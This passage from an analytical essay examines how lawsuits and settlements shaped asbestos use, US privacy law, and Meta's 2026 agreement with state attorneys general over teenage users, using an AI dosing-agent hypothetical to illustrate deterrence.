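Borel's widow could rely on published medical research. In other early cases, RAND recounts, plaintiffs' lawyers produced evidence that several major manufacturers had known of the danger by the 1930s and hidden it from their own employees. The companies replied that what they knew about the danger to factory workers was irrelevant to people who installed insulation elsewhere. The lawyers then looked for evidence that the companies had known of the danger to installers too.

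### Why healthy people sued

By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organizations. RAND estimates that defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion on the claims. Of every $100, $31 went to defense costs, $27 to the claimants' lawyers and expenses, and $42 to the claimants.

Claims for conditions other than cancer rose from about 80% of the total in the 1980s to more than 90% by the late 1990s. Many of these claimants, probably most, could still carry on their daily lives normally. Their claims could still be genuine, because an X-ray might show scarring around the lungs, which many states treated as an injury even if the person felt well.

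Filing deadlines are part of the reason healthy workers sued. At first, many courts counted the deadline from a worker's exposure to asbestos, so the right to sue expired long before the disease appeared. Legislatures then changed the rule to count from when the worker discovered the injury. But scarring on an X-ray now started the clock, and the traditional rule allowed only one suit for the same wrong, so a healthy worker who waited might lose the right to sue over a later cancer. Many states eventually allowed a second suit if cancer developed, and some courts created inactive lists where healthy people's claims could wait.

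Settlement practices also led companies to pay weak claims. If defending a claim costs $20,000 more than settling it, a company saves money by paying the claimant $5,000, even if it is certain to win. Some defendants paid a few hundred dollars on nearly every claim without looking closely at the facts. Lawyers bundled their clients' claims, so a company that wanted to avoid a trial over the mesothelioma cases had to pay the weaker claims in the same bundle. To find more clients, law firms arranged mass X-ray screenings at or near workplaces.

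Each settlement could be sensible for the company that made it and still encourage more claims. R.J. Reynolds had refused to settle with any smoker because it feared this, and the asbestos companies' experience suggests that the fear was reasonable. RAND also checked whether an increase in illness explained the unexpected surge in claims. Mesothelioma rates were close to what researchers had predicted in 1982, so the surge probably came from changes in who sued. After some states began to require medical evidence of impairment and the largest compensation trust changed its payment rules, filings for the milder conditions fell in 2004 and 2005, according to the American Academy of Actuaries (2006).

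Money spent on these claims was not available for people who became seriously ill later. RAND found in interim results that 65% of compensation over the previous decade had gone to people without cancer (EHS Today, *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion*).

### Manville and the compensation trusts

Johns-Manville, the largest producer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its current debts, but it expected an enormous number of future claims. Filing stopped the lawsuits against it while it negotiated with the people it owed.

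Six years later, a court confirmed a plan that became the model for the industry. Manville put assets valued at more than $3 billion, including 80% of its stock, into a trust for present and future victims. In return, the court issued a channeling injunction, which barred claimants from suing the reorganized company and left the trust as their only source of payment from Manville. Congress later wrote this arrangement into the bankruptcy code as section 524(g). Such trusts usually pay a scheduled amount, set mainly by the type of disease, to claimants who prove exposure and a diagnosis, with no jury and no ruling on what the company did.

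A trust has to guess how many people will fall ill over several decades. Manville's planners allowed for 50,000 to 100,000 future claims. By 2001 the trust estimated that up to three million people might eventually file claims. Many trusts pay only a small fraction of what they agree a claim is worth, because paying the first claimants in full would leave nothing for later ones.

### The failed class settlements

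In the 1990s about 20 major defendants tried to settle every future claim against them without going bankrupt. They made one agreement covering the leading plaintiffs' lawyers' pending cases and a second, a class action settlement, covering everyone who might sue later. The Supreme Court rejected the class settlement in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), though it didn't forbid such settlements in general. As RAND explains, the Court objected that nobody had properly represented the different interests within the class. People who are already ill want large payments now, while those who have been exposed but feel well want a fund that will still have money in thirty years. The same negotiators couldn't fairly bargain for both, and many class members could not have known they would ever have a claim.

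Two years later, in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard*, the Court rejected a similar settlement with one of the companies Borel had sued. Class members could not opt out of this settlement, on the theory that there was only a limited sum to share. The Court held that the parties had agreed on the limit instead of proving it, and that the settlement, like the earlier one, failed to address the conflicts among claimants.

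Claims surged after these rulings, and many of the main manufacturers filed for bankruptcy. RAND counted 73 bankruptcies among asbestos defendants by the summer of 2004:

| Period | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 1 |
| 1980s | 20 |
| 1990s | 15 |
| 2000 to summer 2004 | 37 |

Bankruptcy didn't remove the conflict between current and future claimants that had worried the Court. Under section 524(g), a plan needs the votes of 75% of current claimants. Future victims have a court-appointed representative but can't vote. Companies won support by offering current claimants attractive terms. The rule may have given lawyers another reason to sign up healthy clients, since the firms with the most claimants had the most power over the plan.

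As the manufacturers stopped paying, plaintiffs turned to companies on the edge of the industry. These companies had not made asbestos and argued that they were therefore less likely to have known of its dangers (American Academy of Actuaries 2002). RAND thinks this shift weakened deterrence, because executives who believe that liability has little to do with their conduct have no reason to act differently.

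### What happened to asbestos itself

US consumption of asbestos peaked at 803,000 metric tons in 1973, the year of the *Borel* ruling, and was about 50 tons in 2025. *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026), a U.S. Geological Survey summary, attributes the decline to health and liability concerns. By 2000 consumption had already fallen by 98%, and most US manufacturers had stopped making asbestos products or switched to substitutes (Flanagan, *Asbestos*, 2021).

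The first US ban on some asbestos products also took effect in 1973, and in 1975 federal rules prohibited several kinds of asbestos pipe and boiler insulation, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment. Few lawyers would take an asbestos case in those years, so the start of the decline probably owes more to regulation and publicity than to damages. World consumption began to fall only in the 1980s, according to *Worldwide asbestos supply and consumption trends from 1900 to 2000* (Virta, 2003). American lawsuits could explain why US consumption fell earlier, but so could early American regulation.

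A general ban on asbestos had little to do with it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started work on one in 1979 and issued it in 1989, estimating that it would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit sent the rule back for lack of substantial evidence. The court objected, among other things, that the agency had disclosed a method behind many of its estimates only after the public hearings. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1992), the ban survived only for products that nobody was making or importing when the EPA issued it. The law behind the ban came to look like a dead letter, according to Rothschild (2024), and Congress did not strengthen it until 2016.

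EPA tried again in March 2024 with a rule against chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in commercial use. The rule ended imports of the raw fiber that year and gives the last chemical plants until 2036 to stop using it. The chemical industry challenged the rule as too strict, while a union and several health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all of these challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) because no challenger had established standing. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that firefighters had pointed to their higher rate of mesothelioma, but the court considered their claim of increased risk too speculative.

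The rule therefore remains in force, although it doesn't cover the asbestos already in old buildings. The court did not address whether the rule is sound. Two months earlier, it had struck down EPA's rule on another chemical, methylene chloride (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*).

### Liability that arrives too late

The companies that exposed Borel in the 1930s made their decisions more than thirty years before a court held them responsible. A delay like that weakens deterrence even if the company eventually pays in full. Asking for confirmation before a change of dose costs the developer of Ruiz's agent $2 million a year and prevents $6 million of harm. Suppose the injuries took 40 years to appear. If the developer discounts future costs at 5% a year, $6 million in 40 years is worth about $850,000 today, so it leaves the step out. A government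 that discounted at 2% would value the same harm at $2.7 million and want the step taken. In general, with a delay of t years and a discount rate of r, the precaution pays for the company when

B < q × n × L / (1 + r)^t.

The share q also falls if the company may be bankrupt by then. Manville at least had factories, insurance and valuable stock to hand over. A young company might have spent its investors' money and closed before the first person fell ill. A young industry also has the problem of the shipyard study, because a product will have a reassuring safety record until it has been in use long enough for its harm to appear. All of this applies to harms that build up slowly or that nobody can trace for years, but not to an overdose like Ruiz's, which injures her the same night.

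A lack of resources on the plaintiffs' side doesn't explain this failure. By 1995 ten law firms were filing three-quarters of the new claims against the main defendants, so the plaintiffs' side had become a repeat player too. More money might have led to the first suits some years earlier, but workers couldn't sue until the disease appeared.

The case for the litigation is that regulators had done even less. The U.S. Public Health Service documented the danger in asbestos textile factories and urged precautions in 1938, and an advisory body recommended exposure limits from 1947, yet manufacturers kept selling insulation without warnings. Courts imposed a duty to test and warn sixteen years before EPA issued its general ban, and that duty outlasted most of the ban. Nearly all of the fall in asbestos consumption came before EPA's 2024 rule. Lawsuits also provided compensation, which a ban would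 not have done, and claimants had received about $30 billion by 2002.

This argument is convincing for the period after 1973, even if the partial bans deserve some of the credit. It is much weaker for workers exposed earlier. RAND cites a projection of about 89,000 new US mesothelioma cases between 2005 and 2049. In that projection, the yearly number among men falls only slowly after 2005, three decades after companies began to cut back.

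## The privacy litigation

Unlike asbestos plaintiffs, who had scarred lungs or cancer, people who sue over privacy often can't point to any loss, and each person's share of the harm is usually too small to interest a lawyer. Yet US law on personal data grew largely out of lawsuits and settlements. Congress had passed separate statutes for video rentals, cable records, health data and several kinds of financial data, but none that covered most of what Amazon, Google or Facebook collected. (About twenty states have since passed general privacy laws.) A federal agency filled part of the gap, and a few state statutes made small injuries worth suing over by setting a dollar amount in damages for each violation.

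### Consent orders as a substitute for precedent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. When companies began posting privacy policies in the late 1990s, the FTC started treating broken promises in them as deception. It could have written general rules, but the procedure was so slow that the agency had not used it for 32 years, according to a 2010 article quoted in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014). So the FTC relied on individual cases.

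Most of these cases end in a consent order, which resembles a consent judgment but is issued by the agency instead of a judge. The company admits nothing and gives up its right to appeal. The FTC publishes the proposed order for 30 days of public comment before making it final. If the company breaks the order, it owes a penalty for each violation. The maximum per violation was $16,000 when Solove and Hartzog wrote.

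A review of 154 FTC privacy complaints found only six without a settlement agreement. Just one FTC privacy case had led to a judicial opinion. Companies had little reason to fight, since a first violation usually carried no fine and settling let them avoid admitting wrongdoing. The FTC also avoided close cases, according to a former head of its consumer protection bureau. The main burden of settling was supervision, which lasted twenty years in more than half of the orders.

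Solove and Hartzog argue that these orders work like common law, the law that judges build up case by case. Conduct terms normally bind only the company that agreed to them, but privacy lawyers read each new FTC order closely and advise other clients to follow it. The agency's staff cite earlier orders when they propose new cases, and many state consumer laws direct courts to follow the FTC's interpretations. The orders have been fairly consistent with each other. Much of this evidence comes from privacy lawyers and former FTC officials, who are well placed to know but have a stake in the orders being important. It is also stronger evidence of what lawyers advise than of what their clients do.

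### Facebook's orders of 2012 and 2019

According to the FTC, Facebook changed its settings in December 2009 in a way that exposed information some users had chosen to restrict. The resulting order became final in August 2012 and carried no fine. The FTC (2012) said the order required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their information in ways that materially exceeded their privacy settings. Facebook also had to stop misrepresenting how private their data was, set up a privacy program, and pay for an outside audit every two years for twenty years.

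The FTC (2019) alleged that four months later, Facebook removed from its main privacy page a notice that apps used by a person's friends could see that person's information. Facebook kept sharing the information. A personality quiz collected data from about 87 million profiles, and the data ended up with the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). Facebook promised in 2014 to end this kind of sharing, but the FTC alleged that some of it continued until at least June 2018.

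Because Facebook had allegedly broken an order, the FTC could now demand a penalty. The company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. It also agreed to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch, encrypt passwords, and stop using phone numbers for advertising if users had supplied them for security. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter and could face criminal penalties for a false certification. The commissioners approved the deal three to two. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that it did not change the advertising business that gave Facebook its reason to collect so much data.

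The second order is far more specific than the first, which fits Solove and Hartzog's account of a body of law that develops over time. But the FTC needed a second order because, if its allegations were right, the first had failed to control the only company it bound. The parties still disagree about who supervises the 2019 settlement. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta, formerly Facebook, has argued that a federal court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement and the FTC has none.

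### Bargains that no court has tested

Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, argues that settlements can't replace precedent. An order lists what one company must do, without explaining which facts made its past conduct illegal or what security measures would have been enough. Even a company that follows every item can't be sure the FTC will consider its security adequate after a breach.

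Companies also settle under pressure. The FTC can demand documents before any judge has looked at its complaint, and a company that contests a case inside the agency must appeal to the commissioners who brought it. In 2013 Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, observed that the commission had ruled for its own staff in every such appeal for nearly twenty years. The government is the experienced party in these cases and some of the companies are small, which reverses the usual picture of a rich repeat player facing an inexperienced opponent.

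Sperry found only two companies that had fought a data security case instead of settling. One was LabMD, a medical laboratory that the FTC had ordered to adopt a "reasonably designed" security program. In 2018 a federal appeals court assumed that LabMD's security had been unlawfully poor but threw out the order, because a judge could not tell whether the company was complying. LabMD won but ended up bankrupt. The FTC then began to name particular safeguards in its orders, such as employee training, access controls and encryption. Solove and Hartzog had thought the orders were already becoming more specific, but the ruling made the FTC rewrite language it had used since the early 2000s.

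Sperry also thinks real common law would produce better rules because people keep litigating the inefficient ones. That argument is weak, since the models behind it work only under fairly special conditions. The complaint about fair notice is stronger, because a company can't easily learn from an unexplained bargain how much security the law requires.

### The price of a fingerprint in Illinois

Illinois took a different approach in 2008 with its Biometric Information Privacy Act. A company must give written notice and get a written release before it collects a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data and may not sell it. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for statutory damages of $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

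Few people sued at first. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court considered what "aggrieved" meant after an amusement park took a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without the required consent. The court held that the violation itself was enough to sue over, even if nobody had misused the print. Thousands of suits followed, many over time clocks that scanned employees' fingers.

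Fixed sums can greatly affect a company's priorities. Suppose the developer of Ruiz's agent also stores voiceprints from 200,000 users in Illinois and forgot to get their written releases. At $1,000 each, it could owe $200 million. The agent's failure to ask before changing a dose injures 15 people a year, whose losses total $6 million. A lawyer choosing between the two would probably take the voiceprint case, and the developer's lawyers would tell it to fix the consent form first. Fixed sums make small injuries worth suing over, but they also steer lawyers toward violations that are easy to count.

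The best-known case was over Facebook's automatic photo tagging. The company first offered $550 million, but Judge James Donato refused to approve it. The final settlement was $650 million, and close to 1.6 million people claimed at least $345 each. Facebook also agreed to turn off face recognition for class members who had not opted in and to delete their face templates unless they consented.

The potential damages became hard to defend after *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), in which the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. An employee who scanned a finger four times a day for 250 days could in principle claim $1 million, and the White Castle restaurant chain estimated its exposure at more than $17 billion. The court invited legislators to reconsider the law, and in 2024 they limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind. The U.S.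 Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged a federal appeals court to apply the limit to suits already under way, and the court did so in *Clay v. Union Pacific* in April 2026. JD Supra's *BIPA Bellwether* notes that the state's supreme court could still disagree. Galanter expected repeat players to seek rules through legislatures as well as courts, as happened here. But the amendment kept the consent requirement, and $1,000 a person is still a serious threat to a company with many users.

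The suits against Clearview AI are more informative about conduct terms. Clearview had copied billions of photos from the internet to build a face-search tool. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several community groups sued it under the Illinois law without asking for damages. In their 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to permanently deny most private companies and individuals nationwide access to its database, and to deny Illinois police access for five years. A separate class action sought money. Clearview had little cash, so the settlement that a judge approved in 2025 gave the class a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million on an earlier valuation. This meant the victims would profit if the company grew. More than twenty state attorneys general objected to the settlement, partly because it put no new limits on what Clearview could do.

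Both groups of plaintiffs sued the same company under the same statute, and the group that wanted to change the company's conduct got much stricter terms. Timing may partly explain the difference, since the class's lawyers could assume that the ACLU's limits were already in place. But an organization that can refuse money also has a bargaining position that Ruiz and most class members lack.

### Injuries that federal courts recognize

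A statute can create a right to sue, but federal courts still require standing, which includes a concrete injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man complained that a people-search website had wrongly described him as married, wealthy and highly educated. The Supreme Court held that a violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't automatically count as a concrete injury, and told the lower court to reconsider whether he had suffered one. The lower court found that he had and let the suit continue.

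*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made the requirement stricter. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had put misleading alerts on people's files because their names resembled those on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A jury found for a class of 8,185 people. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could recover damages. TransUnion had not sent the other 6,332 people's reports to any business during the period at issue. The Court held that a risk of future harm is not by itself enough for damages.

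Under that rule, a plaintiff can have trouble suing over a dangerous practice until it has hurt someone. More money for lawyers wouldn't help the 6,332. The FTC doesn't need an injured client, but it can treat a practice as "unfair" only if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. Sperry notes that a judge dismissed the FTC's unfairness claims against the router maker D-Link because the agency had not identified anyone whose data or camera a hacker had reached.

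State courts can be more generous. Illinois courts don't apply the federal test, so some plaintiffs with biometric claims have tried to keep their cases in state court by arguing that they suffered no concrete injury, while the companies argued that the plaintiffs had.

### Settlements that pay charities and lawyers

When a class is very large, sending each member a share of the money may cost more than the share is worth. Courts sometimes let the parties give the money to a related charity instead, a practice called *cy pres*. In *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), users accused Google of revealing their search terms to the websites they clicked on. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million, or less than seven cents for each of about 129 million class members. Most of the money would go to six organizations working on internet privacy, some of them at universities the class's lawyers had attended. The lawyers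 would get over $2 million, and class members other than the named plaintiffs would get nothing.

The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether such settlements are fair, but sent it back on the question of standing. A defender could say that a grant for privacy research does more good than seven cents per person. The conduct terms are harder to defend, because Google only had to explain the practice on three of its webpages and could continue it unchanged. The charities' share made the settlement look substantial, and the lawyers' fee didn't depend on whether Google stopped.

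A privacy settlement can benefit users even if it doesn't pay them. In 2024 Google settled a class action over Chrome's Incognito mode by agreeing to delete data and change its policies, but not to pay users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*.

### The jury verdicts and the states' suits

Two class actions went to a jury in 2025. One concerned Flo, a period-tracking app that contained software from Meta, Google and the analytics company Flurry. Flo had already settled with the FTC in 2021, agreeing to get users' consent before sharing their health data and to tell the other companies to destroy what they had received. In the class action, Flo, Google and Flurry agreed to pay a total of $59.5 million to settle. Meta did not settle, and the jury found that it had violated a California eavesdropping law. Judge Donato refused to overturn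 the verdict in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Overturn Menstrual-Data Wiretapping Verdict* (2025) reported.

The jury left the amount of damages to the judge. The plaintiffs asked for the statutory $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025), so every million members would add $5 billion. The case page of the plaintiffs' firm, Labaton Keller Sucharow, listed a hearing for 29 October 2026.

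The other verdict, in *Rodriguez v. Google*, came in September 2025. Jurors awarded about $426 million, or about $4 each, to 98 million people whose app data Google had collected after they switched off a tracking setting. The plaintiffs had requested $31 billion. In January 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to add $2.36 billion of Google's profits or to order Google to stop collecting the data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they faced irreparable future harm. The plaintiffs said Google had changed neither its disclosures nor its data collection since the verdict, according to The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026). Google replied that an injunction would cripple a service that millions of app developers use. Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026) reported that the judge upheld the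 verdict again in late August. Google has said it will appeal.

States have obtained much larger sums. Texas has its own biometric law, which only the attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years to settle claims about the same photo-tagging feature, which it had already shut down. In 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about location tracking, Incognito mode and biometric data, and said it would not have to change any products. Both agreements remain in place.

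New Mexico refused to settle with Meta over Cambridge Analytica when 48 other states did. A jury found nearly 44 million violations, which could have cost Meta $219.5 billion. In October 2026 a judge set the penalty at $25 billion (both figures are from *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026)). That is five times what the FTC got for the whole country. Meta will appeal, and the lawyers interviewed for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) said it has a strong basis for arguing that the penalty is too high.

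### Why notice and consent dominate

The resulting rules fall into five groups:

| Kind of rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Notice | Google's explanations on three webpages in *Frank v. Gaos*; accurate privacy policies under FTC orders |
| Consent | Written releases in Illinois; Facebook's duty to ask before sharing data beyond a user's settings |
| Deletion | Incognito browsing data; Facebook's face templates |
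| Security | Encrypted passwords at Facebook; the safeguards the FTC began to list after LabMD |
| Limits on use | No advertising based on phone numbers supplied for security; Clearview's ban on most private customers |

Notice and consent appear in nearly every campaign, and strict limits on use are rare. One reason is that a deception claim targets the gap between what a company promises and what it does, and the company can close that gap by changing the promise. If a data practice earns $50 million a year and a clearer notice costs $100,000, the company will rewrite the notice. Even the FTC's objections to product design can be resolved with notice. The agency accused the makers of FrostWire, a file-sharing program, of unfairly making users' downloads public by default, and Solove and Hartzog report that the order allowed such designs if users got sufficient notice.

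Limits on use also require more proof, because a plaintiff usually has to explain what harm the use causes, while a misleading statement is wrong whatever happens to the data. As LabMD illustrates, a judge can also check whether a notice appeared on a page much more easily than whether a security program is reasonable. And in Illinois and California, the legislatures had chosen to make consent the rule before anyone sued, so the courts were enforcing the legislatures' choice.

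Unequal resources explain less, since Texas and New Mexico could afford to fight Meta and still got mainly money. The plaintiffs in *Rodriguez* won at trial but couldn't get an injunction. Resources may matter more for the FTC, which had about 1,100 employees in 2012 for all its work. Demanding that Facebook give up a profitable use of data might have meant years in court, so the agency had good reason to accept terms the company would sign.

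Most of these rules aren't relevant to safety. The limits on Clearview are an exception if they keep a stalker from identifying a stranger, and security rules can be too, such as when a leaked address would put someone in danger.

### Whether companies changed what they do

The evidence on companies' behavior is thin. For a study published in 2011, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at large US companies, who said that FTC enforcement had led their firms to treat privacy as more than compliance with particular statutes. But the researchers chose officers regarded as leaders in the field, and privacy officers may overstate their own influence.

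The outside assessments that FTC orders require could have provided better evidence. According to an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, an audit measures a company against fixed criteria, whereas many of these assessments measured it against standards it had set itself. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively from early 2015 to early 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In the 2019 order, the FTC tried to fix this by requiring assessors to do their own testing instead of relying mainly on what management told them.

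The clearest change came in November 2021, when Facebook shut down its photo-tagging system and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. The Illinois settlement didn't require a worldwide shutdown. The company cited public concern and uncertain regulation. Texas had not yet sued, but any state with a similar law could have, so fear of liability is a plausible part of the explanation. A study could test this by comparing face recognition products in Illinois and Texas with the same companies' products in states without a biometric law.

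## The 2026 Meta settlement over teenage users

Privacy suits mostly resulted in notices, consent forms and payments, but in August 2026 Meta agreed to change its products to settle claims by 51 attorneys general that Instagram and Facebook harm teenagers. Both apps will lock teenagers out overnight and after two hours of use a day, unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta will also pay at least $12 billion.

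### Suing over design instead of content

For years, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stood in the way of suits like this. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after Instagram shows her hundreds of dieting videos, she generally can't hold Meta liable for what the videos say.

Her lawyers can instead sue over features that Meta built, such as a filter that shows her face as it might look after cosmetic surgery. Meta could remove that filter without taking down anyone's post. According to a ruling published by FindLaw, injured users, school districts and states brought hundreds of cases on this theory, and the cases ended up in multidistrict litigation before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California.

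In November 2023 she considered each defect the injured users alleged and asked whether the companies could fix it without changing what they published. Claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks and appearance filters survived. But she held that Section 230 barred claims that the companies should have set default time limits, blocked late-night use or made the feed finite, because each change would mean showing users less of what other people had posted.

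The states also argued that Meta had lied. Nearly every state attorney general had been investigating social media companies since 2021, according to the South Carolina Attorney General (2026), and in October 2023 a coalition sued Meta for misleading the public about the dangers to young people and for collecting data from children under 13. A claim of deception depends on what Meta told parents, not on what users posted. The states relied heavily on internal Meta research they obtained through discovery, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

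### Two verdicts and an unfinished trial

Juries began to decide these cases in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a test case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

That same month a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection laws, a verdict also reported by News From The States. On 6 August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people. (The $25 billion penalty over Cambridge Analytica came from a separate case.)

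The coalition's own trial began on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. It was supposed to last through October, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), but Meta settled on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) states that the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years. The trial may well have brought those talks to a close. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, credited the settlement to the evidence emerging in court and a bill pending in California.

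Galanter would have expected Meta to settle. A loss would have helped the rest of the coalition and thousands of private plaintiffs, so Meta had much more at stake than the four states' damages. The settlement prevented that loss but ended only the governments' claims.

The settling states gave up a chance at much more money. New Mexico's two awards come to $942 million, or about $440 per resident. California's guaranteed share is $1.5 billion, or about $38 per resident, paid over ten years. Keller's *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, who is still suing, accused the states that settled of accepting "peanuts". But New Mexico's awards are still at risk on appeal, and the other states could not count on juries as generous as New Mexico's. Texas's separate $1 billion deal with Meta brings the potential total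 to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

### The terms of the consent judgment

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out two versions of the main limits. The stricter one applies only if Meta's competitors accept similar terms.

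| Term | Now | If competitors accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users under 18 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Overnight block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payments to the governments | $12 billion | About $17 billion |

Meta must also silence teenagers' notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes from them, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that doesn't use their personal data to select posts, and Meta will prompt them to take breaks.

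These terms work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Within a year, it must be able to sort its users into children under 13, teenagers and adults accurately enough to meet set thresholds.

An auditor chosen jointly by Meta and the states will check compliance, with access to raw data, internal documents and staff. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. This arrangement is stronger than the outside audits under the FTC's 2012 order. The public will see much less than the states. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) mentions public summaries of the findings, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently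 have to keep the full reports confidential. If so, parents couldn't check how often strangers with bad intentions contact children on Instagram.

These are some of the most precise conduct terms from any of these campaigns. A judge can easily tell whether an app opened at 2 a.m., but not whether a security program is "reasonably designed," as the LabMD order required. The terms also matter for safety if less late-night and compulsive use protects teenagers from serious harm, as the states alleged, but this has not yet been shown. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wants obligations tied to results, with someone other than Meta measuring how much harm young people experience.

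Most of the terms last ten years. Only the participating governments and courts can enforce them, so a parent whose child gets past the overnight block can't sue Meta for breaking the agreement. JURIST also reports that the agreement expressly sets no standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. A plaintiff in Florida can point out that Meta built a two-hour limit, but can't argue that the settlement makes such a limit a legal duty.

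The settlement's influence on other companies will probably come from their fear of similar suits. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, thinks it puts AI developers on notice that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children. Several states have since brought similar suits against OpenAI.

### How Meta's competitors come into it

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Suppose a girl spends three hours a day on Instagram and two on TikTok, and the new limit cuts her Instagram time by an hour. If she spends that hour on TikTok, she is online as long as before, and Meta has lost a fifth of her online time to a competitor. If TikTok has the same limit, her total drops to four hours and TikTok gains nothing. On this question, at least, Meta's commercial interest and the states'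 interest in safety therefore both favor applying the limit to competing apps.

The agreement turns that shared interest into a condition, which it calls industry-wide adoption. Bansal and Hendrix name TikTok, YouTube and Snap as the companies that must accept "substantively equivalent obligations", including comparable payments. (AEI mentions only TikTok and YouTube's owner, Google, and Meta addressed its public appeal to the same two.) A competitor can meet the condition in any of these ways:

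- It signs a settlement, consent decree or other commitment much like Meta's.
- A state or federal law or regulation imposes equivalent duties on it.
- It complies voluntarily and someone verifies that it does.

Once the condition is met, the stricter limits apply and Meta owes roughly $5 billion more. By Keller's figures, that averages about $98 million per attorney general who signed. Keller describes the payment as a bounty for imposing rules on a company's competitors and found no precedent for it. The tobacco agreement also gave states a financial reason to deal with outside companies, but it did so by threatening to cut the states' payments.

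Under the settlement, a state that settles comparable claims with one of Meta's competitors on easier terms must offer Meta the same terms. For example, a state that let teenagers use TikTok for three hours a day could end up with a three-hour limit on Instagram too. This discourages states from making lenient deals. Likewise, if Meta accepts stricter terms from one of the settling states, it must extend them to all the others within 30 days.

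A new app can also undo industry-wide adoption. It counts if it works much like the existing ones and has at least five million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it, all for four months in a row. Without this provision, Meta could be held to a one-hour limit while teenagers moved to an app without one. But the provision also gives the states a financial stake in whether a young company accepts rules written for Meta.

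Meta's offer of $5 billion and tighter limits could mean that binding its competitors is worth at least that much to the company. Or Meta may think its competitors are unlikely to agree, in which case the offer cost it little and made the settlement look 40% larger.

### Whether the competitors have joined

On 25 September 2026, just before a trial, TikTok settled with Alabama, its first agreement with a state on these claims. According to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*, TikTok will limit teenagers to two hours a day, block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. and prompt them to take a break after 15 minutes of continuous use. The changes apply only to teenagers in Alabama.

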